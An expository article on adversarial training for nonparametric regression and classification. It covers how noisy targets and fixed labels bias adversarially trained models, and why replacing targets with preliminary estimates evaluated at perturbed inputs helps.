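# Replacing noisy training targets with preliminary estimates in adversarial training

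## Adversarial training, noisy targets and measures of error

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do little damage to its predictions. At each step, the training procedure moves every training input to a nearby position where the model does badly, then adjusts the model to do better there. The target, meaning the answer the model should give, normally stays as the data set recorded it, errors included. A small family of methods instead first estimates what the target would have been without the noise, then trains adversarially against that estimate. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) set out this idea explicitly for regression, the prediction of a numerical quantity.

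### The regression model

The data consist of n pairs, each with an input X and a recorded target Y. An input is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, so it has d coordinates between 0 and 1. The target follows

Y = f\*(X) + noise.

The true function f\* is the conditional mean of the target, which is the average target over all cases with the same input. The noise has mean zero and finite variance and does not depend on X. The analyst observes only pairs of inputs and noisy targets. In nonparametric regression, the analyst assumes that f\* is reasonably smooth but does not assume a formula for it.

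Suppose there is one coordinate and the true function is f\*(x) = 2x. Five neighbouring data points might look like this:

| Input X | True value f\*(X) | Noise | Recorded target Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.29 | 0.58 | +0.05 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

At X = 0.30 the recorded target is a quarter too high. An ordinary least-squares fit, which minimises the average squared gap between recorded targets and predictions, can tolerate this because errors in opposite directions largely cancel over many points. In classification the target is a class label instead of a number, and a noisy target is a label that may be wrong, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat.

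### The min-max objective and its training loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in the most damaging direction, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which lets an attacker make one with little computation. The method computes how the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each input coordinate, then shifts every coordinate by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On images of handwritten digits, this raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

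Their explanation was that many tiny shifts add up. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, moving each input by a barely noticeable 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For regression with squared loss, the problem is to choose the function f that minimises

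(1/n) Σᵢ max { (Yᵢ − f(x′))² : ‖x′ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ h }.

The inner maximum is the attack, taken over every input x′ within distance h of the original Xᵢ, where h is the perturbation radius. Most work measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows each coordinate to change by at most h. The outer minimum is the training. The target Yᵢ does not depend on x′, so it stays fixed when the input is perturbed. From here on, "ordinary adversarial training" refers to this procedure with fixed targets.

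No formula solves the problem for a neural network, so practitioners alternate between its two halves:

1. Initialise the network's weights.
2. For each training pair, look for the worst input within radius h. Start from a random point in the permitted region, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and take a small step uphill. If the step leaves the region, project back to the nearest permitted point. Repeat several times. This is projected gradient ascent.
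3. Hold the inputs from step 2 fixed and adjust the weights downhill on the average loss at those inputs.
4. Return to step 2, since the worst inputs change whenever the weights do.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 to increase the loss, staying within a radius of 8. Both distances are on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

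Neither the uphill search nor the weight update is exact. The search can stop at a local maximum, although when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. For the weight update, they relied on Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that the gradient at the worst input gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search has found a true maximum. Common networks satisfy neither condition, so the justification is empirical. In their experiments, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

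The table above shows what one pass of the loop does with a noisy target. In this example, X = 0.30, Y = 0.75, h = 0.02, and the current model already equals the true function. The search moves the input down to 0.28, where the model predicts 0.56, and the squared error rises from 0.0225 to 0.0361. The weight update then pulls the prediction at 0.28 towards 0.75. Since 0.56 is the correct value there, the update makes the model less accurate. Imaizumi proved that errors of this kind can persist however large the sample is.

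Keeping the target is sensible for many image problems, because a panda with invisible speckle added is still a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to requesting labels for new points from a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards agency NIST, likewise describes the method as inserting adversarial examples "with their correct labels". This assumes that the recorded label was right and that moving the input has not changed the right answer. In regression, the second assumption generally fails too. Even a noise-free target of 0.60 is off by 0.04 once the input has moved to 0.28.

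Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks at radius 8/255 (the same radius as above, with pixel values rescaled to 0–1). The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at this radius were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

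### Noise, perturbation and poisoning

Noise in the targets is different from perturbation of the inputs, although both corrupt a training pair. Target noise is accidental error in Y that is present before training begins and averages to zero under the regression model. An adversarial perturbation is a change to X that an optimiser chooses to maximise the current model's loss. The optimiser chooses it again as the weights change, and it need not average to zero. Some defences also add random noise to inputs on purpose, which is unrelated to errors in Y. For example, randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of an input.

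The timing of an attack also matters. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training data. Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. The trainer alters inputs to simulate such attacks, but no attacker has tampered with the data set itself. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, make the same distinction and caution that results about poisoned samples may not apply to attacks on future inputs.

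Estimating clean targets by averaging over neighbouring points removes noise because the noise has mean zero. But an attacker who chooses the false targets can push a whole neighbourhood of them in one direction, which shifts the average too.

### Mean squared error and sup-norm error

How good an estimate f̂ looks depends heavily on how we measure its distance from the true function f\*. The mean squared error is the average of (f̂(X) − f\*(X))² over inputs X drawn from the data distribution, and its square root is the L2 error. The sup-norm error is the largest gap |f̂(x) − f\*(x)| anywhere in the domain. Both measures compare f̂ with f\*, not with the noisy targets.

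An estimate can have a small mean squared error but a large sup-norm error. Suppose the true function is zero on [0, 1], the inputs are uniform, and the estimate is zero except for one triangular spike of height 1 and width w. The mean squared error is w/3, which is about 0.0003 when w = 0.001 and approaches zero as the spike narrows, while the sup-norm error is 1 at every width.

Without an attacker, almost no input lands on the spike, so the mean squared error describes the estimate fairly. An attacker with radius 0.01 can move any input within 0.01 of the peak onto the peak. If the spike is away from the edges, 2% of all inputs then have an error of 1, no matter how thin the spike is.

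Peng and Yang give a more extreme case, an estimate that stays wrong at roughly eⁿ evenly spaced points and is accurate elsewhere. A finite set of points does not affect the mean squared error, which can still shrink as fast as theory allows. But every input lies within e⁻ⁿ of a bad point, so an attacker who can move inputs that far keeps the error under attack from shrinking. Small mean squared error therefore does not protect against attacks by itself. Small sup-norm error rules out bad points, and it also bounds the L2 error, since an average cannot exceed a maximum.

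### Consistency, smoothness and the best possible rate

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. This is a minimal requirement that doesn't specify how fast the error must shrink. To judge speed, statisticians fix a class of possible true functions and consider each estimator's worst-case error, which is its largest expected error over that class. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any estimator can make this worst-case error shrink.

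The usual class is defined by Hölder smoothness, with an exponent β. For β up to 1, a function f belongs if

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C ‖x − z‖^β

for all x and z and some fixed constant C. At β = 1 this caps the slope; the function 2x qualifies with C = 2. The square root of x climbs too steeply near zero for that and has exponent 1/2. Larger exponents put the requirement on derivatives: with β = 1.5, the first derivative must exist and satisfy the same inequality with exponent 0.5. A higher β means a smoother function, and one that is easier to estimate.

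Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, state the minimax rate for sup-norm error, a result they credit to Charles Stone's work of 1982, as (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)). For the squared sup-norm error this becomes

n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

The result requires the input density to be positive on the whole domain, because no method can recover f\* in a region without data.

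A high dimension d is the main reason the rate is slow. With β = 1 and a single input coordinate, the rate is n^(−2/3), and halving the squared error takes a little under three times as much data. With ten coordinates, the rate is n^(−1/6), and halving the error takes 64 times as much. Mean squared error has the same minimax rate without the logarithm, so accuracy at every point requires surprisingly little more data than accuracy on average, provided the estimator can achieve it. It is harder to establish whether a neural network can. Imaizumi observes that many classical estimators are weighted sums of basis functions, which makes their largest error tractable to analyse. Deep networks do not have this form, and earlier theory mostly covered only their mean squared error.

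### Nearest neighbours and pseudo-labels

K-nearest-neighbour regression is a classical estimator that does control the largest error. It estimates f\* at a point x by averaging the recorded targets of the k training inputs closest to x. In the table, the five-neighbour estimate at 0.30 is (0.46 + 0.63 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.71)/5 = 0.61, which is closer to the true value of 0.60 than the recorded target of 0.75 is. The estimate is also defined at every x in the domain, not only at the training inputs, which is useful because adversarial training moves the inputs.

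The choice of k balances two errors. The k neighbours lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so a large k mixes in targets from points where f\* has a different value. A small k leaves too much noise in the average. The error from noise is of order √(log n / k), where the log n factor is needed for the bound to hold at all points simultaneously. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, proved that with high probability the sum of these two terms bounds the error everywhere in the domain, up to constants. Setting k proportional to n^(2β/(2β+d)) balances them and attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, for β no greater than 1. With a thousand points, one coordinate and β = 1, k is on the order of 100.

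Jiang also showed that if the inputs lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the surface's dimension instead of the full space's, without any change to the method. This matters for high-dimensional data, where the rate for the full space would be too slow to be useful.

In classification, a looser counterpart is the pseudo-label, a label that a model assigns to an input and that then serves as a training target. Typically, a classifier trained on a small labelled set predicts classes for a much larger unlabelled set, and a second round of training uses those predictions as labels. A pseudo-label can also replace a recorded label suspected to be wrong. A regression estimate of 0.61 in place of 0.60 does little harm, but a pseudo-label that names a single class is either right or wrong. If it is wrong, adversarial training teaches the model to predict the wrong class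 at the worst inputs it can find within radius h.

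## What noisy targets do to an adversarially trained model

Recorded targets cause two problems in adversarial training. They contain noise, which distorts the fit even at small perturbation radii. They also stay fixed when the attack moves the input, which does the most harm when the true function changes a lot within the radius.

### How noise becomes a penalty on slope

Take one input coordinate, squared loss and a smooth model f. Close to a training input X, the model nearly coincides with its tangent line, so moving the input by t changes the prediction by about f′(X)t, where f′ is the slope. The gap between target and prediction becomes

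Y − f(X + t) ≈ (Y − f(X)) − f′(X)t.

The attack makes this gap as large as it can. It moves the full distance h, in whichever direction adds to the existing gap instead of offsetting it. The worst loss is therefore about

(|Y − f(X)| + h|f′(X)|)² = (Y − f(X))² + 2h|Y − f(X)||f′(X)| + h²f′(X)².

The formula is exact for a straight line. The first term on the right is the ordinary squared loss. The middle term, the cross term, multiplies the slope by the size of the gap between the target and the prediction. The last term penalises slope by an amount that does not depend on the target. If the model equals the true function, the gap is the noise, and the cross term averages 2h|f′(X)| times the mean absolute noise (about 0.8 standard deviations for Gaussian noise). Although the noise averages to zero, its mean absolute value is positive, so more data will not remove the cross term.

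In the earlier example at X = 0.30, with Y = 0.75, h = 0.02 and a slope of 2, the worst loss was 0.0361. Of this, 0.0225 is ordinary loss, 0.0120 is the cross term and 0.0016 is the pure slope term. With a noise-free target of 0.60, only the 0.0016 would remain. The cross term shrinks in proportion to h and the pure slope term in proportion to h², so at small radii most of the penalty on the slope comes from noise.

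With noisy targets, adversarial training settles on a slope that is too small, because a flatter model reduces the loss an attack can add while raising the ordinary loss only a little. Suppose the true function is 2x, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Ignoring the ends of the interval, the straight line with the lowest expected worst-case loss has a slope of about 1.8 at radius 0.02 and about 1 at radius 0.1, even with unlimited data. At radius 0.1, the fitted line is off by about half a unit at x = 0 and x = 1. Without noise, the best line has a slope of exactly 2 at both radii.

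With many input coordinates and the ℓ∞ norm, the sum of the absolute partial derivatives replaces |f′|. That sum can be large even if every derivative is small, just as many tiny shifts add up in a linear classifier.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) derives the same expansion for linear models, but measures the gap from the clean target. This gap is zero at the true coefficients, so the cross term disappears, which is the basic argument for training against an estimate of the clean target. The pure slope term remains because the clean target is still the true function's value at the original input. If the target could change with the input exactly as the true function does, both the cross term and the pure slope term would be zero at the true function, even with noise in the target.

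### A fixed target can fail without any noise

Imaizumi's proof that ordinary adversarial training can be inconsistent uses an example with only two possible inputs, which are equally likely. Their first coordinates are 0.3 and 0.7, and all their other coordinates are 0.5. The true function is −1 where the first coordinate is below 0.4 and +1 where it is above 0.6, and it rises linearly in between. The noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and the attack may change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

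Partway through, the printed proof gives the two points true values of 0 and 1, then goes back to −1 and +1 at the end. Keeping −1 and +1 throughout repairs the argument and also shortens it:

1. From 0.3 the attack can reach any first coordinate between 0 and 0.8, and from 0.7 any between 0.2 and 1. Everything from 0.2 to 0.8, including both data points, is within reach of every training input.
2. Take any point z in this shared region. Since the attack can always move to z, the worst loss for each training pair is at least (Yᵢ − f(z))².
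3. The average of these losses is smallest when f(z) equals Ȳ, the mean of the recorded targets. No function can bring the training objective below the value this gives, which is the sample variance of the targets.
4. The constant function Ȳ reaches that value, so it is a minimiser. Any other minimiser must also equal Ȳ throughout the shared region, since a different value at any z would raise the average.
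5. The fit therefore predicts Ȳ at both data points. Its squared errors there are (Ȳ + 1)² and (Ȳ − 1)², which average 1 + Ȳ².

The mean squared error is thus at least 1 for every sample, regardless of size. The proposition guarantees only a constant error with probability at least one half. As the sample grows, Ȳ approaches zero and the model predicts roughly 0 for both points, as it would if it ignored the inputs.

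None of the five steps uses the noise. The outcome is the same with clean targets of −1 and +1, so even a perfectly accurate preliminary estimate, held at the original input, could not help in this example.

Two-point data also violate the assumption in Imaizumi's positive theorem that the input density is bounded away from zero over the whole domain, so strictly the failure and the remedy concern different kinds of data. But the large radius causes the failure, and the two-point distribution only makes it easier to show. Every point of the unit cube lies within 0.5 of the centre in each coordinate, so an attack of radius 0.5 can reach the centre from any training input, and steps 2 to 4 hold with z at the centre. The constant Ȳ then minimises the objective for any data set. With uniform inputs, no noise and a true function of 2x, this constant is about 1, which is wrong by about 1 at both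 ends of the interval.

A radius of 0.5 is extreme, and the proposition shows only that ordinary adversarial training fails for some combination of function, data and radius. In the noise-free line example, adversarial training did no harm at radius 0.1. In simulations with a radius of 1/8, Imaizumi found that training on the recorded targets sometimes but not always matched training on a preliminary estimate, and concluded that the size of the bias depends on the shape of the true function.

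### Overfitted networks at vanishing radii

A later theorem appears to contradict this. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that some networks fit every noisy regression target throughout its perturbation region and still have nearly the best possible mean squared error. For n data points, these networks need on the order of n log n parameters, only slightly more than n.

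The theorem puts two limits on the radius. It must be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs, and it must also be below

n^(−1/d − 2β/(d(2β+d))),

where β is the smoothness of the true function and d the number of coordinates.

Under the limit on distance, no two perturbation regions overlap, so the argument behind Imaizumi's example does not apply. A network can form a small plateau of height Yᵢ over each region and follow a good estimate of the true function everywhere else. Each of the n plateaus has a volume of at most (2h)^d, so the other limit keeps their total volume to at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This is the minimax rate for mean squared error, so the plateaus are just small enough not to worsen the rate.

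Noisy targets increase the network's sup-norm error. The network reproduces the noisy target at each training input, so this error is at least as large as the largest noise value in the sample. The error has a narrow spike at each of the n training inputs, like the one in the discussion of error measures.

In low dimensions the permitted radii are very small. Among a thousand uniformly random inputs on the unit interval, the smallest gap is typically around one millionth, so the radius must be less than two ten-millionths. Imaizumi keeps the radius above a fixed positive number as the sample grows, so the two results do not conflict. In high dimensions points lie much further apart, so the limit on the radius is easier to meet. The theorem establishes only that such networks exist, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether any training algorithm finds them.

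They also give a lower bound on the error under attack for networks that minimise the adversarial training loss. The bound is a term proportional to the noise variance times n(4h)^d, minus a term for how much the true function changes within the attack radius. The 4 replaces the 2 in the plateau volume because an attacker can move inputs into a plateau from up to a distance h outside it, which doubles its effective width.

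### Accurate on average, fragile under attack

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new cases well. Hao and Zhang showed that such a model can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They studied linear regression with more coefficients than data points, where many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and took the shortest. They assumed that the variation in the inputs is spread over many weak directions and that the noise is not too small. Under these conditions, the fit's ordinary error goes to zero as the sample grows, but its error under an attack of any fixed size grows without bound.

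Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01 at random, so every input has length 1. The true coefficients are all zero, so the 100 training targets are pure noise, with standard deviation 1. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the model can fit each noise value by adding a multiple of the corresponding input to its coefficients, which gives a coefficient vector of length about 10. A new input is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so its prediction error is typically about 0.1. An attacker who moves the input by a distance of 0.1 along the coefficient vector shifts the prediction by 0.1 × 10 = 1. A random move of the same length would shift it by about 0.01.

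Noise causes the fragility. Hao and Zhang point out that, without noise, the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer. An attack therefore cannot move the model's predictions further than it could move the true function's.

Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang proved that ridge regression, which penalises long coefficient vectors by adding their squared length to the loss, does not solve the problem at any penalty strength. Either the error under attack still grows without bound or the ordinary error becomes far worse than that of the unpenalised fit. They describe ridge regression as a variant of adversarial training, and its penalty resembles the pure slope term but has no cross term. They did not analyse min-max training itself. They obtained a similar result, which does not cover ridge penalties, for very wide two-layer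 networks whose weights move so little in training that the network behaves like a linear model.

### Wrong labels in classification

Keeping the target fixed while the input is perturbed is mostly harmless in image classification. Shi and colleagues cite a minimum distance of 0.21 between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation radius is 8/255, or about 0.03. A correct label therefore stays correct when the image is perturbed, and the remaining problem is labels that were already wrong.

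Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting noisy labels makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attack when the data form clusters. Their theorem assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class and a reasonable share of the data, and that each training label is flipped independently with a small probability. Given enough data, every ball almost certainly contains at least one mislabelled training point. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can move any input in the ball onto a mislabelled point, where a classifier that fits every training label gives the wrong answer.

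If ten balls each hold a tenth of the data and 1% of labels are flipped, about 5,300 training examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that an attack succeeds on every input. The classifier could be wrong only at the fifty or so mislabelled points, so an ordinary test would not detect the problem.

They also constructed artificial data on which classifiers are more robust to attack if they do not fit the flipped labels. In a family of classifiers too rigid to reproduce the flips, the best classifier makes no errors with or without an attack. A more flexible family contains classifiers that reproduce every flip and still make no errors without an attack, but every classifier in that family that fits all the labels fails on at least 10% of inputs under attack.

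Sanyal and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, then trained networks until they fit the flipped labels. Adversarial error rose with the share of flipped labels. For a DenseNet121 network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped, an attack radius of about 0.004 produced 80% adversarial error; with 70% flipped, a radius of about 0.001 was enough. They also found mislabelled images in the original data sets, but report that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust, because ordinary training also favours simple class boundaries that pass too close to the data.

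The assumption about clusters is a strong one. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, did without it. Choose any bounded region, let μ be the share of the data inside it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If a fraction η of labels is flipped at random and the training set has at least

(8N / (μη)) log(2N/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at radius ρ. If the region contains all the data, that is at least one quarter. The law makes no assumption about the type of model or the training method, so it also covers an adversarially trained network that fits every label.

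The law's weakness is that the number of examples it requires, N, grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the law requires more than 10^784 examples, whereas the experiments showed the effect with 50,000. No proof could close this gap for all data and all classifiers, because on a high-dimensional sphere they found classifiers that fit an exponentially large noisy sample and remain almost perfectly robust. They conjecture that real networks are vulnerable because the kinds of functions they tend to learn spread the influence of a wrong label well beyond the mislabelled point.

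The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Random flips are nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning. Given twice the perturbation radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, they cause at least half the adversarial error that the best-placed wrong labels would. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 (about 9% of labels wrong) and CIFAR-100 (about 40%), and found that the human errors did less damage than random flips at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled tended to be unusual ones with few close neighbours, so a wrong label there affects few other images. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore probably overstate the benefit of cleaning a real data set.

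### When adversarial training leaves wrong labels unfitted

All of these results concern classifiers that fit their wrong labels, but adversarially trained classifiers often do not, at least for a while. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary with adversarial training over 100 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20% or 40% of the training labels flipped. By the end, the ordinarily trained networks fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones. The adversarially trained networks fit the wrong labels much less often, and the difference was largest on MNIST.

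Their explanation is that a mislabelled image usually has many correctly labelled neighbours. Adversarial training applies each label to a region around its image, and the regions around the correctly labelled neighbours leave too little room for the network to fit the mislabelled one. They checked this by sampling 100 points around each mislabelled CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary networks grew confident in their predictions at those points after about 60 epochs, while adversarially trained networks stayed uncertain.

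This smoothing is consistent with the slope penalty derived above. A model's output has to change steeply to reproduce an isolated wrong target, and adversarial training penalizes steep changes. In regression, the penalty also flattens slopes that belong to the true function. Within a class of images, the true function has no slope to flatten, so the penalty mostly removes errors.

The protection has limits. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST reached roughly the same test accuracy with flipped labels as without them, but on CIFAR-10 some of the harm remained. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that robust models misclassified, under both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a model's predictions for original and perturbed inputs. Some of these images were mislabelled, but others were unusual images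 with correct labels. The methods did not distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat labelled as a dog, and the failure to fit unusual images accounts for part of the drop in ordinary accuracy.

With enough capacity and training time, an adversarially trained network eventually fits almost all of its labels, including most of the wrong ones, and smoothing no longer protects it. Shi and colleagues reproduce learning curves for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 in which the error on attacked training images falls almost to zero while the error on attacked test images stays near 50%. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

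Deliberately adding wrong labels can delay robust overfitting. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, flipping labels either in the search for the worst input or in the weight update. Flipping them only in the search raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness, because an attack based on the wrong label pushes the image further into its own class, so it is no longer hard to classify. Flipping them only in the weight update reduced robust overfitting, and the final network was more robust at higher flip rates, up to 30%. Above that rate, training became unstable.

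The full method flips a new random selection of labels each epoch and raises the proportion when robustness on held-out data begins to fall. With a larger network and TRADES-AWP, a strong existing method, it improved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2% without reducing robustness under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

Errors in the recorded labels may still be harmful. A recorded error is the same in every epoch, so a network can eventually memorise it, whereas a label that Zhang and colleagues flip in one epoch is usually back to its recorded value in the next. If they flip 40% of labels evenly among the other nine classes, an image has its recorded label 60% of the time and each of the others about 4% of the time. Over many epochs the network learns from something close to that average, which favours the recorded class without training the network to be certain of it. Zhang and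 colleagues also assumed that the recorded labels were correct.

These image experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and those on adversarial training used either randomly flipped labels or unmodified standard data sets. They don't show how much correcting human annotators' errors would improve a network's robustness.

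## Evaluating the estimate at the original or at the perturbed input

A preliminary estimate Ŷ is defined at every point of the domain, so the trainer can evaluate it at either the training input Xᵢ or the perturbed input x′. The original-point target, Ŷ(Xᵢ), stays fixed while the attack moves the input. The perturbed-point target is Ŷ(x′). Both targets remove most of the noise, but only the perturbed-point target changes with the input as the true function does.

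### The preprocessed objective

Imaizumi uses perturbed-point targets. Training looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max { (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² : ‖x′ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ h }.

This is the preprocessed objective, so called because Imaizumi's name for Ŷ is the preprocessed output. It differs from the ordinary objective only in having Ŷ(x′) where the ordinary one has Yᵢ. The training procedure adds one step before the ordinary loop and changes both halves of the loop:

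1. Before the loop starts, fit Ŷ to the recorded pairs, for example by k-nearest neighbours, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. In the search, look for the point x′ where Ŷ and f differ most, evaluating both functions afresh at every step.
3. In the weight update, hold the targets Ŷ(x′) fixed along with the points x′, and reduce the average squared gap between Ŷ(x′) and f(x′).

The gradient that guides the search is 2(Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))(∇Ŷ(x′) − ∇f(x′)), so it depends on the gradients of both the estimate Ŷ and the network f. With a nearest-neighbour estimate, the target changes only when the search crosses into a region with different neighbours, so ∇Ŷ(x′) is zero almost everywhere.

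Replacing each Yᵢ with Ŷ(Xᵢ) once and then running the ordinary loop would be easier, but the search would then compare the prediction at x′ with the estimate for a different input, Xᵢ. In the running example, X = 0.30, h = 0.02 and the model already equals the true function 2x. The recorded target of 0.75 gave a worst squared gap of 0.0361. The five-neighbour estimate at 0.30 is 0.61. Using it as the target at 0.28 gives a squared gap of 0.0025, and the weight update still pulls a correct prediction upwards. If the estimate is also 0.01 too high at 0.28, the perturbed-point target there is 0.57 and the squared gap is 0.0001.

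Evaluating the estimate at the perturbed input also gives each location a single target. If the estimate is evaluated at the original input instead, a location where perturbation regions overlap receives one target from each training input whose region contains it. Minimizing squared loss then produces a compromise between these targets, as in Imaizumi's two-point example.

### One example with three targets

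Let the input x be standard normal, Y = x + ε with standard normal noise ε, and the model be a line through the origin, f(x) = bx. The true slope is 1, and the attack can move x by up to h. The sample is unlimited, so any error comes from the objective.

**Noisy targets.** Before the attack, the gap Y − bx equals (1 − b)x + noise. This is normal with mean zero and variance s² = 1 + (1 − b)². The attack adds h|b| to the size of the gap, so the expected worst loss is

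s² + 2h|b|s√(2/π) + h²b².

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. At h = 0.5, the true slope gives 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05, while a slope of 0.52 gives the minimum, 1.23 + 0.46 + 0.07 = 1.76. The best slope falls as the radius h grows and reaches zero at h = √π/2, or about 0.89. At h = 1, the best line therefore predicts the same value for every input.

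**Clean original-point targets.** The target is now x itself, and the expected worst loss is

(1 − b)² + 2h|b||1 − b|√(2/π) + h²b².

Lowering the slope from 1 by a small amount u reduces the last term by about 2h²u and increases the middle one by about 2h√(2/π)u. The true slope is therefore best for any radius below √(2/π), which includes h = 0.5. At h = 1 the reduction is larger than the increase, and the best slope is 0.5.

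When the target is the clean value at the perturbed point, x′, the gap between the target and the prediction is (1 − b)x′. The expected worst loss is then (1 − b)² times the mean of (|x| + h)². For any radius h, this loss is zero at b = 1 and positive at every other slope.

The table gives each fitted line's mean squared error against the true function in three cases: no attack, the worst attack when the right answer is the true value at the original input, and the worst attack when the right answer is the true value at the perturbed input.

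| Radius | Training target | Best slope | No attack | Attack, original value | Attack, perturbed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Noisy | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | Clean, original-point | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Clean, perturbed-point | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Noisy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 1 | Clean, original-point | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Clean, perturbed-point | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

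At radius 0.5, removing the noise is enough, and it makes no difference where the trainer evaluates the target. At radius 1 it does.

In practice the clean target is only an estimate. Least squares on 400 noisy pairs typically misses the true slope by about 0.05, so suppose that Ŷ(x) = 1.05x. The perturbed-point loss is then zero at b = 1.05, and the model reproduces the estimate's error exactly. At x = 2 its prediction is 0.10 too high, which can't be detected from the training loss. With original-point targets, the error also affects the best slope, which is 1.05 at radius 0.5 and 0.525 at radius 1.

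The same happens with more flexible models. If a network can reproduce Ŷ, then f = Ŷ brings the preprocessed objective to zero, and any other minimiser must agree with Ŷ everywhere within h of a training input. Adversarial training therefore copies the estimate into the network without correcting its errors, so the estimate has to be accurate at every input the attack can reach.

### Staying the same or being correct

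The last two columns of the table correspond to different goals, keeping the output the same near an input and making it correct at every nearby input. For example, a model might predict heating demand from outdoor temperature. If someone tampers with the thermometer, the right prediction is still the one for the original temperature, because the weather has not changed. But if the day really is a degree colder, the model should predict higher demand.

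In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction at x′ with. Their definitions are for classifiers but extend to any loss function. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) use their own names for two of them in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*.

| Prediction at x′ compared with | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues | Corresponding training target |
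|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction at x | Prediction change | – | Model's own output, as in the TRADES penalty |
| True label at x | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball | Original-point |
| True label at x′ | Error region | Exact in the ball | Perturbed-point |

The three measures agree if the model is right at x and the true label is the same throughout the region. Otherwise they can differ widely. A classifier that always predicts the true label has no error-region risk, because no attack can find a mistake, but it can score badly on the other two measures wherever the true label changes nearby.

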